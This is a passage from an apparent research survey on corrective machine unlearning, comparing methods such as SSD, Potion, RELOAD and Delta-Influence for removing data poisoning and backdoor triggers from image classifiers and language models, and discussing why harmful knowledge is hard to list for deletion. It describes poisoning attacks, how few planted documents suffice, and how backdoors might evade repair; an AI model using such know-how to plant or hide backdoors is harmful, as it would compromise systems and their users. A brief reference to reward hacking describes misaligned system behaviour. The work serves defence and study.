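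This account fits an older finding that developers can weaken backdoors by pruning a small number of weights. It may also explain why 50 images are enough. A parameter's importance is averaged over images, so 50 images with the same white pixels should give high importance to much the same parameters as 500 would. The 450 missed images make up less than 1% of the retain set, so they barely affect the average over that set. In retraining, however, those 450 images are the model's only examples of the white pixels.

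SSD may have failed the strongest confusion test for a simpler reason. When half the labels in both classes are wrong, the model has little chance to learn to tell cats from dogs, and shrinking its parameters cannot add that ability. But SSD also did not help in a weaker version of the test, with 5% of the CIFAR-10 data manipulated, where three quarters of the cats and dogs kept their correct labels, so the importance ratios seem the better explanation there.

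### Scrub on two-class data

Goel and colleagues used PCam to test whether the poisoning results held on a medical task. Retraining, fine-tuning and the bad teacher again did poorly until the developer had found most of the poisoned data, and SSD again did well at low values of α. Scrub also did well, though it had done poorly on CIFAR-10.

Scrub's success on PCam had been predicted because the dataset has only two labels, so pushing the model away from the wrong one is enough. Its success therefore depends as much on the task as on the method, and would probably carry over to other yes-or-no classifiers, such as spam filters and malware detectors.

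### Choosing settings without the right answers

SSD and Scrub both have settings that the developer must choose. Accuracy on ordinary validation images is a poor guide for choosing them because those images do not contain the trigger. The damaged model scores 90.5% on them, so a developer who looked only at that number would prefer to leave the model unchanged. Corrected accuracy would be the right guide, but a developer facing a real attack may be unable to measure it.

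Goel and colleagues therefore relied on their substitute score, the average of validation accuracy and the share of the forget set with changed answers. The damaged model scores about 45%, since none of its answers have changed. Because the two parts are weighted equally, a setting that lowers accuracy much more can still score higher. Suppose one setting changes the answer on 80% of the found images and leaves accuracy at 90.5%, while another changes 90% of them and lowers accuracy to 81.6%. The scores are 85.3% and 85.8%, so the second setting is chosen.

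Some of SSD's loss on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from the rule rather than from the method. When Goel and colleagues plotted every SSD setting at α = 0.5, a few combined strong unlearning with the highest retain accuracy. But the developer would need some way of recognising those few.

The search also takes time. Goel and colleagues tried ten thresholds with five values of λ for each, or 50 combinations. At 1.8 minutes each, that comes to 90 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining. Calculating the importance ratios once and reusing them should shorten the search considerably. Scrub has no such shortcut, and its eight settings took 17 minutes each, so its full search took more than two hours.

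### What the benchmark left out

The benchmark uses only small image classifiers and two simple manipulations. Goel and colleagues didn't add harder manipulations because existing methods, including retraining, already failed on these. They mention language models only as a possible extension.

No clean images entered the forget set by mistake. Such errors would probably affect the methods differently. For each one, retraining would lose a good example, which hardly matters, but Scrub would push the model away from a correct answer, and SSD would start to dampen parameters used for ordinary images. The methods might rank quite differently at low values of α, where a few wrongly flagged images could make up much of the forget set.

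The simulated attackers also knew nothing about the repair. SSD looks especially vulnerable to an attacker who knows about it, because SSD depends on the backdoor being concentrated in a few parameters. An attacker who managed to spread the backdoor's effect over many parameters might defeat SSD altogether.

### Failure with every poisoned example known

Harder attacks can defeat unlearning even when the developer has found all the bad data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight methods the complete set of poisoned examples, so α was 1. Retraining on the remaining data would have completely removed the poison's effects, but none of the methods consistently matched that result using at most 10% of the original training compute.

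The eight methods included SSD, Scrub and several kinds of further training on the retain set. The models were ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, which Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data with four kinds of attack:

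- An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's accuracy on everything.
- A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen image. They used the imperceptible Witches' Brew attack.
- A backdoor attack on GPT-2 used the word "Disney" as its trigger. They flipped the label of training reviews that contained it.
- A Gaussian attack, their own invention, adds faint random noise to training images or text representations. It does no noticeable harm, but anyone who kept a record of the noise can test whether the model still shows traces of it.

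The results depended heavily on the attack. With 1,250 poisoned images, the indiscriminate attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 69.6%. Ten more passes through the clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. Scrub reached 84.2%, which seems to contradict the paper's statement that Scrub "completely fails" against this attack. Further training of only the last few layers lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 63.8%.

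No method removed the targeted attack from the image classifier. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set, weakened the attack but lowered accuracy by well over ten points. The attack fooled the original model on only about 30% of its target images, so this evidence comes from the cases where it worked.

The Gaussian results show a privacy failure, but they do not show that a corrective repair would fail, because the noise never harmed the model. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an auditor could recognise 2.8% of the noise patterns before unlearning and should recognise only 1% after perfect unlearning. Further training on clean data left the figure at 2.8%, and adding noise to that training lowered it to 1.5%. Several methods that failed this test had passed a standard membership inference test, which is worrying for anyone who relies on such tests to confirm a deletion.

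Pawelczyk and colleagues contrast SSD's failure on Gaussian noise with its success against BadNet in the earlier benchmark, and attribute the difference to their own attacks being more adversarial. SSD's failure against Witches' Brew is better evidence for that claim, because there the model actually gave wrong answers.

They offer two hypotheses about why the methods failed. The first is that poisoned examples move the model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps than the compute budget allows. They tested this by fitting a simple classifier to features from a ResNet-18. Removing 384 poisoned images shifted the classifier much further than removing 384 random clean ones.

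The second hypothesis is that training on clean data moves the parameters almost at right angles to the direction needed to undo the poison. If so, no amount of such training would help much, and a method would have to use the poisoned examples themselves. The evidence comes from a linear model on synthetic data, attacked with indiscriminate poison. The hypothesis fits poorly with the same paper's CIFAR-10 result, where further training on clean data repaired most of the damage from the same kind of attack. It may still hold for targeted attacks, but the paper does not test it on them.

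A larger compute budget would eventually fix this failure for a developer with a complete list of the bad data, because retraining without that data gives the right model. It would not help a developer whose list is incomplete.

### Simple attacks with a complete list

The results are much better when the attack is simple and the list of bad data is complete. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods and included a case study on removing poison, which assumed that the model's owner had identified all of it. One attack added a small patch to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and relabelled them as class zero. The other swapped labels between five pairs of classes, using 2,500 or 5,000 images.

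Nearly all the methods tested, including Scrub, SSD and the bad teacher, neutralised the backdoor while keeping the model accurate on ordinary images. There were five exceptions, one of which made the model predict class zero for every image. The methods ranked differently on swapped labels. SSD removed the effect of the false labels but lowered general accuracy, while FCS and NIU, which had failed on the backdoor, were among the best against 2,500 swapped labels.

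Most methods removed a basic backdoor in *MUBox*, but the same backdoor survived fine-tuning and Scrub in the 2024 benchmark when part of the poisoned data was missing from the list to be unlearned. This suggests that the incomplete list caused the failures, rather than a general weakness in the methods, although the two studies used different models and amounts of poison.

Li, Thuraisingham and Wei also measured success differently, by counting how often the model gave the attacker's chosen label, class zero, to an image with the patch. A model that answers at random gives that label 10% of the time. So does a properly retrained model, because a tenth of the test images really belong to class zero. Corrected accuracy would distinguish the two models. This may be why the bad teacher passed one test and failed the other.

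### How much poison is enough

A larger training set may not dilute the poison that a developer has to leave behind. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The same 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The pattern was the same when the poison entered during fine-tuning.

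*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a security analysis, reports that the 250 documents used in the attack contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest training run. A hundred documents were generally too few for the attack to work.

These counts apply directly to retraining after an incomplete clean-up, because the new model is trained on a smaller attack. The attack's success depends on how many poisoned documents remain, which α alone does not determine. If the attack stops working when 100 documents remain, a developer facing 250 planted documents has to find 150 of them, an α of 0.6. With 2,500 planted, the developer has to find 2,400 (α = 0.96), and with 25,000 planted, 24,900 (α = 0.996). The 80% threshold on CIFAR-10 therefore probably reflects an attack with 500 images and should not serve as a general rule.

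The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that this result does not prove 250 documents could teach a model something more complex, such as leaking private data. The largest model tested was also much smaller than today's leading systems.

A developer would struggle to collect a forget set by random inspection. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training run contained roughly one poisoned document in 620,000, so someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding even one.

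## Methods designed for a partly known forget set

Since 2024, researchers have designed several methods for developers who have found only a few of the bad training examples. Two of them, Potion and RELOAD, use those examples to identify the parameters responsible for the fault, in the hope that the missed examples depend on the same parameters. Delta-Influence searches the training data for the examples that caused a known failure. A few methods don't require the developer to have identified any bad training examples, and need only trusted examples or new examples of the same fault.

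### Potion: dampening fewer of the wrong parameters

SSD could remove a backdoor when given only a tenth of the poisoned images, but it made the model's other answers worse. Schoepf and Foster, who worked on both SSD and Potion, attribute this to two causes, and Potion changes both.

The first is the importance ratio, which SSD calculates from noisy estimates. SSD divides by a parameter's importance on the retain set. If that importance is really 0.01 but is estimated at 0.0001, the ratio is a hundred times too large, and SSD shrinks a parameter that the model needs for ordinary images.

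Potion measures importance differently. It asks how much a small change in a parameter alters the length of the model's output, treated as a vector of scores, one per class:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\, \lVert f(x_k;\theta)\rVert_2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

Here *N* is the number of images and *f(x<sub>k</sub>; θ)* is the output for image *k*. An earlier variant of SSD used the square of the output's length. Squaring multiplies each image's contribution by twice the length of its output, so a few images with large outputs can dominate the average. Dropping the square makes extreme values rarer. With everything else equal, it reduced the average accuracy loss from 2.62 to 1.41 percentage points.

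The second cause is the rule for choosing settings. Potion starts with a setting so mild that it changes very few parameters. It then tries stronger and stronger settings on the damaged model until the share of found images that still get the attacker's label has fallen to a fifth of its original level.

It does not aim for zero, because the benchmark's attack relabelled images as "airplane" whatever they showed, and about a tenth of them really were airplanes. A repaired model should still classify those images as airplanes. The substitute score in the 2024 benchmark rewarded every changed answer, which favours settings that make the model misclassify real airplanes. Schoepf and Foster suspect that this caused SSD's worst losses. They add that a real attacker would gain nothing by relabelling an image with its own class, so the problem is mostly a product of the benchmark.

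The paper's results partly support the suspicion. Ordinary SSD lost an average of 3.76 points of accuracy with the new search, compared with 5.68 with the old one, and it undid more of the poison's effect. The paper reports that the search reduced the accuracy loss to 46% of its former level, but that figure matches the results for the search combined with the squared measure. The figure for the search alone should be 66%.

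The next table gives averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images. "Healed" is corrected accuracy as a percentage of the score of a model retrained without any poison. The damaged model already scores 18.2%, partly because the attacker's label is sometimes right.

| Method | Healed, α from 0.1 to 1 | Accuracy change (points) | Healed, one image found | Accuracy change (points) |
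|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 | 68.0% | −1.3 |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.7 | 18.2% | 0.0 |
| Retraining | 40.7% | 0.0 | 19.5% | +0.1 |
| No repair | 18.2% | 0.0 | 18.2% | 0.0 |

Potion is also fast, taking 11 seconds on CIFAR-10 compared with 141 for retraining. It calculates importance only once, in about 4 seconds, and then takes about 0.2 seconds to try each setting.

When every poisoned image had been found, Potion healed 94.5%, hardly more than its average over all values of α. It apparently gains little from a longer list. Retraining healed 99.99% when the list was complete, so retraining is still the better choice for a developer who is confident that nothing is missing from it.

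The single-image result is striking, since one image out of 500 is an α of 0.002, but it depends heavily on the search's step size. Potion healed 50% from one image when the search moved in steps of 1%, and 81% when each step doubled the strength. With one image, the share of wrong answers can only be 0% or 100%, so the search stops as soon as that one answer changes. Small steps make it stop too early, while larger steps happen to help by overshooting that point. A developer with one bad image would have no obvious way to know which step size to use.

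Schoepf and Foster then tested harder triggers on a Vision Transformer, a different kind of image model, without adjusting the settings. They used Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand. For the familiar white pixels, Potion healed 97.3% on Imagenette and 70.8% on ImageNet. Removing a trigger only gets rid of the wrong answer, and on ImageNet the model still has to pick the right one from a thousand classes.

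A trigger that appeared in a random corner of each image was no harder to remove when the developer had found at least a tenth of the poisoned images. When the developer had found only one, no method made any difference. A single image shows the trigger in one corner and gives no sign that it can also appear in the other three.

The hardest trigger was a faint wave pattern spread over the whole image. Potion healed 80.8% on Imagenette. On ImageNet it healed 68.0%, compared with 65.1% for retraining and 43.9% for no repair, but results varied too much between runs for the gap between Potion and retraining to be meaningful. Potion's large advantage over retraining therefore holds for small, separable triggers and may disappear for patterns that blend into the image.

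They did not test swapped labels, arguing that a model has to memorise each mislabelled image individually, so nothing connects the images that were found with those that were missed. This is convincing for scattered mistakes, but much less so for the cat and dog test in the 2024 benchmark, where every wrong label belonged to one of two classes and followed the same rule. Retraining improved steadily on that test as more of the wrong labels were removed, so a partial list clearly had some value.

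### RELOAD: resetting parameters and training again

RELOAD, the method in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, replaces suspect parameters with fresh random values and then trains the model again. It began as a privacy tool. A company that keeps a person's records until it has finished unlearning them risks leaking them in a data breach. RELOAD lets the company delete the records at once and unlearn later, using a summary it stored at the end of training.

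The summary is a gradient, which lists for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Because the loss *L* is a sum over examples, the developer can recover the forget set's gradient by subtraction:

$$\nabla L(S) = \nabla L(D) - \nabla L(D \setminus S)$$

RELOAD first moves all the parameters a little way in this direction, which increases the error on the forget set:

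$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\left[\nabla L(D) - \nabla L(D \setminus S)\right]$$

The number η sets the size of the move. RELOAD makes only one move, because a second would require computing the gradient at the new parameters, and the company has already deleted the data needed for that. A developer repairing a poisoned model still has the bad images, so they could make as many moves as seemed useful.

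The second step chooses which parameters to reset. Each parameter θ<sub>k</sub> gets a "knowledge value":

$$KV_k = \frac{\left|\nabla_k L(D) - \nabla_k L(D\setminus S)\right| + \varepsilon}{\left|\nabla_k L(D)\right| + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. RELOAD resets the parameters with the lowest knowledge values, up to a proportion the developer chooses. For example, suppose two parameters each have a gradient of 0.10 on the full data. The first has a gradient of 0.09 on the retain set, a difference of 0.01, so its knowledge value is about 0.1. The second has a retain-set gradient of −0.05, so its value is about 1.5. RELOAD would reset the first parameter before the second.

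The method resets the parameters where the forget set has the smallest gradient. The paper argues that a small gradient means training has already fitted the parameter closely to those examples. But a parameter unrelated to the forget set will also have a small gradient, and the formula cannot distinguish the two cases.

An experiment on house numbers, in which a digit classifier had to forget the class "8", suggests that the reset is imprecise. After the first step, the model still gave "8" as its most probable answer. After the reset, it put nearly everything into one class, which was "2" in one run and "8" in another. Only the last step, fine-tuning on the retain set until the loss stops falling, restored the other nine digits. RELOAD therefore looks like a partial retraining that keeps whatever the reset leaves intact.

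RELOAD did well with short lists on the image tests from the 2024 benchmark. With 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, its corrected accuracy was high even when the developer had found only ten of them. It also beat most other methods on swapped labels at low α, where SSD had failed. The bad teacher did better than RELOAD against poisoning on CIFAR-100, but took nearly three times as long.

RELOAD greatly reduces ordinary accuracy when it is used against poisoning. Averaged over α, it lost about 8 points on poisoned CIFAR-10 models, which started at 91%, and about 13 on poisoned CIFAR-100 models, which started at 74%. On swapped labels, it lost at most about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and about 5 on CIFAR-100. The paper describes RELOAD as a viable approach for every form of corrective unlearning explored so far. That seems too generous for poisoning, where the losses are at least as bad as those that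 made SSD unattractive.

The paper also tests an easier version of the problem, in which the developer corrects the found images and puts them back in the training data. RELOAD did far worse on this version, even though it had more information about the right answers. It lowered the accuracy of poisoned CIFAR-100 models by 73 points to about 1%, the level of random guessing among a hundred classes.

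### Why the last step does not bring the backdoor back

If the developer has found only ten of a hundred poisoned images, the other ninety are still in the data that RELOAD uses for its final fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues found that a model trained from scratch on data like this still learns the backdoor. In the reported results, RELOAD largely avoids relearning it, which is unexpected given that finding.

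One possible explanation is that the fine-tuning is too short. On the poisoning tests, RELOAD took 24% to 37% as long as full retraining. The ninety missed images make up about 0.2% of the retain set, so nearly all of this training is on ordinary images. The loss of accuracy fits this explanation, because a model that has recovered to only 83% accuracy probably hasn't finished relearning ordinary images and may not have learned the missed ones either.

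Training length cannot be the full explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning takes about as long and leaves the backdoor in place. But ordinary fine-tuning starts with the backdoor intact, so the missed images only have to maintain it, whereas after a reset they would have to rebuild it.

Both explanations predict that the backdoor could return if the developer trained for longer. Measuring corrected accuracy at intervals during the final step would test this. If corrected accuracy rose and then fell while retain accuracy kept improving, RELOAD's success would depend on stopping at the right moment, and a developer who does not know the trigger could not tell when to stop. Later training on the same data could also bring the backdoor back.

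### Delta-Influence: tracing a failure back to its source

Potion and RELOAD both start from known bad training examples. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single failure of the finished model. Suppose a car's camera system classifies a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square on it as "speed limit". The developer has the photograph, the model and the full training data, and wants to find the training images that caused the mistake.

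Influence functions are the usual tool for such questions. They estimate how the model's answer on a test input would change if a given training example counted for slightly more. Let *z* be the test photograph together with the label the model gave it, and *z<sub>i</sub>* a training example. The influence score is

$$I(z_i, z) = \nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i)$$

The score is high if training on *z<sub>i</sub>* moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the model surer of its answer on *z*. *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. (Li and colleagues print a minus sign in front of the formula. That would turn the drop they describe for poisoned images into a rise, so the sign here follows their description.)

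An ordinary influence method calculates this score for every training example and removes those above a threshold. Li and colleagues tried two leading versions, EK-FAC and TRAK. EK-FAC found only a few of the poisoned images and flagged many clean ones, so retraining without the flagged images left the attack in place and lowered accuracy.

Delta-Influence looks at how the score changes when the developer alters the test photograph. Each alteration *g<sub>j</sub>* gives the photograph a random label and also blurs it, rotates it or shifts its colours. The change for training example *i* is

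$$\Delta I(i,j) = I(z_i, g_j(z)) - I(z_i, z)$$

A poisoned training image supports one link, between the yellow square and the answer "speed limit". Changing the label removes that support, and the score falls sharply. Li and colleagues call this influence collapse. In their test on CIFAR-100, with 125 poisoned images among 50,000, the scores of all the poisoned images fell under every alteration plotted, while clean images showed no consistent trend.

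The scores of some clean images also fall sharply under one alteration or another. The method therefore repeats the calculation with many alterations and flags a training image only if its score falls past a threshold in nearly all of them. The new label contributes most to detection, and the blurring and rotating mainly reduce false alarms.

Once the developer has a list of suspect images, it can use any unlearning method. Retraining and fine-tuning gave the best results here because they tolerated clean images on the list. SSD and Scrub removed the attack when the list was reasonably accurate, but the model lost a lot of accuracy when the list contained many clean images.

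The tests covered BadNet, Witches' Brew, and an invisible pattern spread over the whole image. Li and colleagues report that Delta-Influence led to better unlearning than five other detection methods in every setting. The success against Witches' Brew is the most useful result, because inspectors may find none of its images. The general lower bounds on detection don't rule out this success, because they apply to a detector that learns only from labelled examples. Here the developer also uses the damaged model and a known failure.

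The claim that one failing image is enough needs qualification. The method has two settings, the threshold and the number of exceptions it allows. Li and colleagues tuned their detectors on a small validation set, balancing detection accuracy against false alarms. Measuring accuracy or false alarms requires knowing which images are poisoned, so the experiments seem to have used more information than a developer with one misread stop sign would have.

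The search also traces only the failure that prompted it, so a second backdoor would stay in the model until someone noticed a failure it caused. And the developer needs a gradient for every training example, which is manageable for 50,000 small images but would be very demanding for a model trained on billions of documents.

### Repair without the original data or a forget set

Developers sometimes no longer have the training data, or never had it because they downloaded a finished model. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) applies task arithmetic to this situation, treating the difference between two versions of a model as a direction that the developer can add or subtract.

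The developer collects or makes a small set of examples with the suspected fault, such as new photographs of stop signs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit". These need not come from the original training data. Fine-tuning the damaged model θ on them makes the fault stronger and produces new parameters θ<sub>c</sub>. The developer then moves the original model the opposite way:

$$\tau = \theta_c - \theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta - \lambda\tau$$

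The number λ sets how far to move each parameter from its original value in the direction opposite to fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raised one parameter from 0.50 to 0.54 and λ is 2, the repaired value is 0.50 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.42.

The identified fraction does not apply here because there is no list of training examples. The method depends instead on guessing the fault correctly, so a set of yellow squares will not help if the attacker used a blue triangle. The fine-tuning also teaches the model other things, such as that "speed limit" is a common answer, and subtracting τ removes those as well.

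SAP, or Scaled Activation Projection (2025), works from examples that are probably right. It is meant for wrong labels and takes as trusted the training examples on which the model's loss is low. A layer of the network multiplies its incoming signals, called activations, by a matrix of weights *W*. SAP finds the main directions that the trusted examples' activations follow and builds a matrix *P* that keeps those directions and weakens the others. It then replaces the weights with

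$$W' = WP$$

SAP reduces the effect that signals unlike those from trusted examples have on the model's answer. The developer needs no forget set, but the method relies on low loss being a good sign of a correct label. That assumption is reasonable for scattered mistakes, which are hard for a model to fit. It would be a poor one for a backdoor, because a model that has learned the trigger fits the poisoned images easily, and SAP might select them as trusted examples.

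### Faults that spread through a graph

Linked data creates a further difficulty. A graph neural network trained on a social network classifies each user partly from data about connected users. If an attacker adds false links or wrong labels to some accounts, this also affects how the model classifies neighbours whose own records are correct. Removing the altered accounts from the training data does not by itself undo what the model learned about the accounts around them.

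Cognac, the graph method that did better than retraining when 5% of the bad data was identified, looks for the points whose outputs depend most on the identified bad ones. It then trains the model to represent these points less like the bad ones and more like their other neighbours in the graph. A separate step pushes the model away from the wrong labels on the identified points while ordinary training continues on the rest.

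In a graph, the links that spread the fault also help with the repair, because they indicate where to look first. A stop sign photograph in CIFAR-style data has no recorded connection to other photographs, so the developer has to infer which ones share its fault. Results on graphs at an α of 0.05 are therefore a poor guide to results on images at the same fraction.

### Several kinds of corruption at once

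Schoepf later co-wrote *Redirection for Erasing Memory*, which aims at a universal method for unlearning corrupted data. It sorts unlearning tasks by how much of the corrupted data has been identified and by how regular the corruption is, from unrelated individual errors to a pattern that all the corrupted examples share.

These two properties explain many of the earlier results. A backdoor is highly regular, so a few examples can be enough to locate the parameters behind all of them, and Potion does well even when α is low. Scattered labelling mistakes have nothing in common, so the found ones contain no information about the missed ones, and at a low α no method could be expected to correct the missed ones from the found ones alone. Retraining handles both backdoors and scattered mistakes when the list is complete. Swapped labels between two classes are less regular than a backdoor but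 more regular than scattered mistakes, which may be why results on them differ so much between methods.

The paper's method, REM, adds new neurons to the network during unlearning and directs the corrupted examples' influence into them. Deleting or switching off those neurons should then remove the corruption. In tests on image classifiers, REM did well across the tasks, while earlier methods failed on kinds of tasks they weren't designed for.

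RELOAD also handled more than one kind of manipulation, but it considerably reduced the model's accuracy. Potion and Delta-Influence each handled several triggers. This is a narrower achievement, because the developer still has to know that the problem is a trigger and not annotators' labelling errors. The table compares the three methods.

| Method | What the developer must have | Manipulations tested | Lowest α with a useful result | Cost in ordinary accuracy |
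|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potion | Damaged model, training data, at least one poisoned image | White pixels, moving trigger, wave pattern | 0.1 for most triggers; a single image for white pixels | 1.4 points on average on CIFAR |
| RELOAD | Damaged model, retain set, gradient on the full data | White pixels, swapped labels | 0.1 | About 8 to 14 points for poisoning, up to 5 for swapped labels |
| Delta-Influence | Damaged model, training data, one failing test input | White patch, invisible pattern, Witches' Brew | No forget set needed | Depends on how many clean images it flags and on the unlearning method used afterwards |

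All the corrective experiments in this group used images or graphs. Of the three methods in the table, only RELOAD was also tested by its developers on language models. In that test, models that had learned biographies of invented authors, including Llama-2-7B, had to forget some of those authors. When 1% of the authors were to be forgotten, RELOAD succeeded in eight minutes and the model's general usefulness improved slightly. At 5% and 10%, usefulness fell sharply. The developer in this test knows exactly which authors to remove and supplies questions about them, so the result is not evidence that RELOAD could repair a language model from an incomplete list of poisoned documents.

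The final fine-tuning in that experiment used at most 195 retained samples because computing power was limited. A set that small could still be useful for correction, because a person could read every sample and remove anything suspicious, whereas nobody could check the whole retain set. A developer who fine-tuned only on checked samples would have much less reason to worry about teaching the model the same fault again, although so few samples may not be enough to restore what the reset destroyed.

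## Why the data to be forgotten is hard to list when the target is harmful knowledge

If a patient asks the developer of a language model to remove their medical record, the developer may struggle to find every copy but can usually tell whether a given page belongs to the record. But a government official who asks the developer to make the model unable to help with a chemical weapon specifies only an outcome, so the developer has to work out which documents to delete to achieve it.

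Most unlearning methods need the documents that are to be forgotten. The (ε, δ) definition takes a forget set as an input, and so do Scrub, SSD and Potion. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) defines unlearning for privacy as removing knowledge that is a subset of the training data. In its definition of unlearning for content regulation, the developer doesn't have to be able to identify any such subset. The paper compares this to corrective unlearning, where the developer also lacks a full list. But a developer who has found 400 of 500 poisoned images is missing 100 specific images, whereas there may be no definite number of missing documents when the target is knowledge about a chemical weapon.

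The scope of a privacy request can also be unclear. Bogen and colleagues consider a person who wants the developer of an image generator to remove their photographs. The request might cover only pictures of that person alone, or also family photographs, or even pictures where the person walks past in the background. Current deletion laws tend to use concrete criteria, such as all data associated with a particular user account, but there are no comparable criteria for data about a dangerous subject.

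### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that researchers now call unlearning. Removal eliminates the effect of chosen training data on the model's parameters, most reliably by training a new model without that data. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, either by training the model further or by leaving it unchanged and putting a filter around it. They think suppression is closer to alignment, the training that shapes how a model behaves, than to unlearning.

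The patient wants the record removed, and filtering the model's outputs would not address a complaint that nobody consented to the record's use. The official cares about outputs and might accept a model that still contained the knowledge if it could be relied on never to reveal it.

That reliance is hard to justify when suppressed knowledge can return. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test whether unlearning removes information or only suppresses it. As Roger describes the test in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, the tester takes a set of independent facts that the model should have lost, retrains the model on some of them, and checks whether its accuracy on the others rises. Because none of these facts can be inferred from the others, a rise suggests that the information was still in the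 parameters.

Removal can only delete what the training data contains, which Bogen and colleagues call observed information. Latent information is what a model can derive from it. Suppose one document says that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model trained on both may conclude that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. The developer can delete either document but cannot delete the conclusion, because no document states it.

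Bogen and colleagues place abstract concepts and skills, such as gravity or mathematical reasoning, at the complex end of latent information. The ability to help with a chemical weapon belongs there too. A developer who wants to remove that ability has to translate it into a list of documents, but the relevant documents are scattered, the subject has no agreed boundary, and the same documents have legitimate uses. Even a complete list might not be enough.

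### Finding scattered documents

A training set collected from the web has no subject index. For a privacy request, the developer can at least search for a name. But a passage relevant to a weapon might be in a history book or an industrial safety manual, might use unfamiliar terms, and might cover only a small part of the subject. The tools for searching at this scale are machine learning models, which make mistakes.

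Even a low error rate causes trouble when the relevant documents are rare. Suppose that 10,000 documents out of a billion are relevant, and that a classifier correctly labels 99% of both the relevant and the irrelevant documents. It will miss 100 relevant documents and flag about ten million irrelevant ones, so only about one in a thousand flagged documents will be relevant. Ten million documents are too many to review by hand, so the developer can either delete them all or set a stricter threshold and miss more of the relevant ones.

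It is uncertain how much damage a hundred missed documents would do. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 poisoned documents, but a hundred partial accounts of a difficult procedure might teach a model very little.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that broader knowledge is harder to trace to its sources. Removing the effect of specific training examples is relatively straightforward. General knowledge is spread over many examples, though a developer may still be able to trace it. An ability that arises from a combination of skills, such as language understanding and reasoning, can't be traced to any identifiable set of examples. They therefore consider privacy and legal compliance the most viable use of unlearning, though they also see promise in removing the effects of poisoned data.

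### Too narrow and too broad

Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show that a developer who can find all the relevant data may still not know what to delete, because the concept has no clear edge. Suppose a developer wants an image generator that cannot draw Spiderman. Deleting every copyrighted picture of him would leave photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes, from which the model may learn what he looks like. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form might well work, but it would ruin the model for most other purposes. Many possible lists fall between these extremes, and the concept of Spiderman does not determine which is right.

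The image generator CommonCanvas shows how a model can still reproduce a character when the list of excluded images is too narrow. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse under stated conditions. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs, from places such as Disney World, in which he appears. The model produced an image that closely resembles him when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse".

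The image is good evidence that a list can be too narrow, but it does not show that a model can reconstruct Mickey Mouse from unrelated material, because he was in the photographs. The developers had chosen their data by licence, but the resemblance depends on what a picture shows.

CommonCanvas also shows a weakness in the retraining standard. Bogen and colleagues treat CommonCanvas as the model a developer would get by retraining without the unlicensed pictures. By that standard, it has forgotten the pictures perfectly, but it still draws the mouse.

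The retraining standard compares an unlearned model with one trained on *D∖S* and takes the forget set *S* as given. Suppose one engineer lists the unlicensed pictures of Mickey, a second adds the holiday photographs, and a third adds every cartoon mouse. Retraining then gives three different reference models, and an unlearned model might match the first almost exactly but be far from the other two. The definition doesn't specify which reference is correct, so a good score shows only that the method approximated deleting one particular list. Bogen and colleagues describe the choice of list as difficult and perhaps arbitrary.

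The same standard would also penalise a model for never drawing Mickey Mouse if a model retrained without the data on the first engineer's list sometimes did. Retraining fails with poisoned data because some of the poison is still in the retain set, but here it can fail even after the developer has deleted everything on the list.

With language models, the data is also hard to list because the same fact can be worded in many ways. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) use the term "under-forgetting" for knowledge that resurfaces when somebody paraphrases a question or asks it indirectly, and they say that existing benchmarks miss such cases. A forget set that covers a fact in only one form may therefore look adequate if the test uses the same form.

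Some harmful material has reasonably clear boundaries. Bogen and colleagues give the examples of intimate images shared without consent and the detailed structure of an especially dangerous virus. They object to targets such as "synthetic biology" or "chemistry", which cover far more than anyone wants to remove.

Barez and colleagues expect developers to define such targets by repeated revision. They compare this to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Designers often have to rewrite the reward after the system finds an unintended way to earn it. A developer could likewise extend the forget set each time somebody found another way to get harmful help from the model. This can improve the list, but it doesn't show when the list is complete, and it depends on testers finding each gap before someone with bad intentions does.

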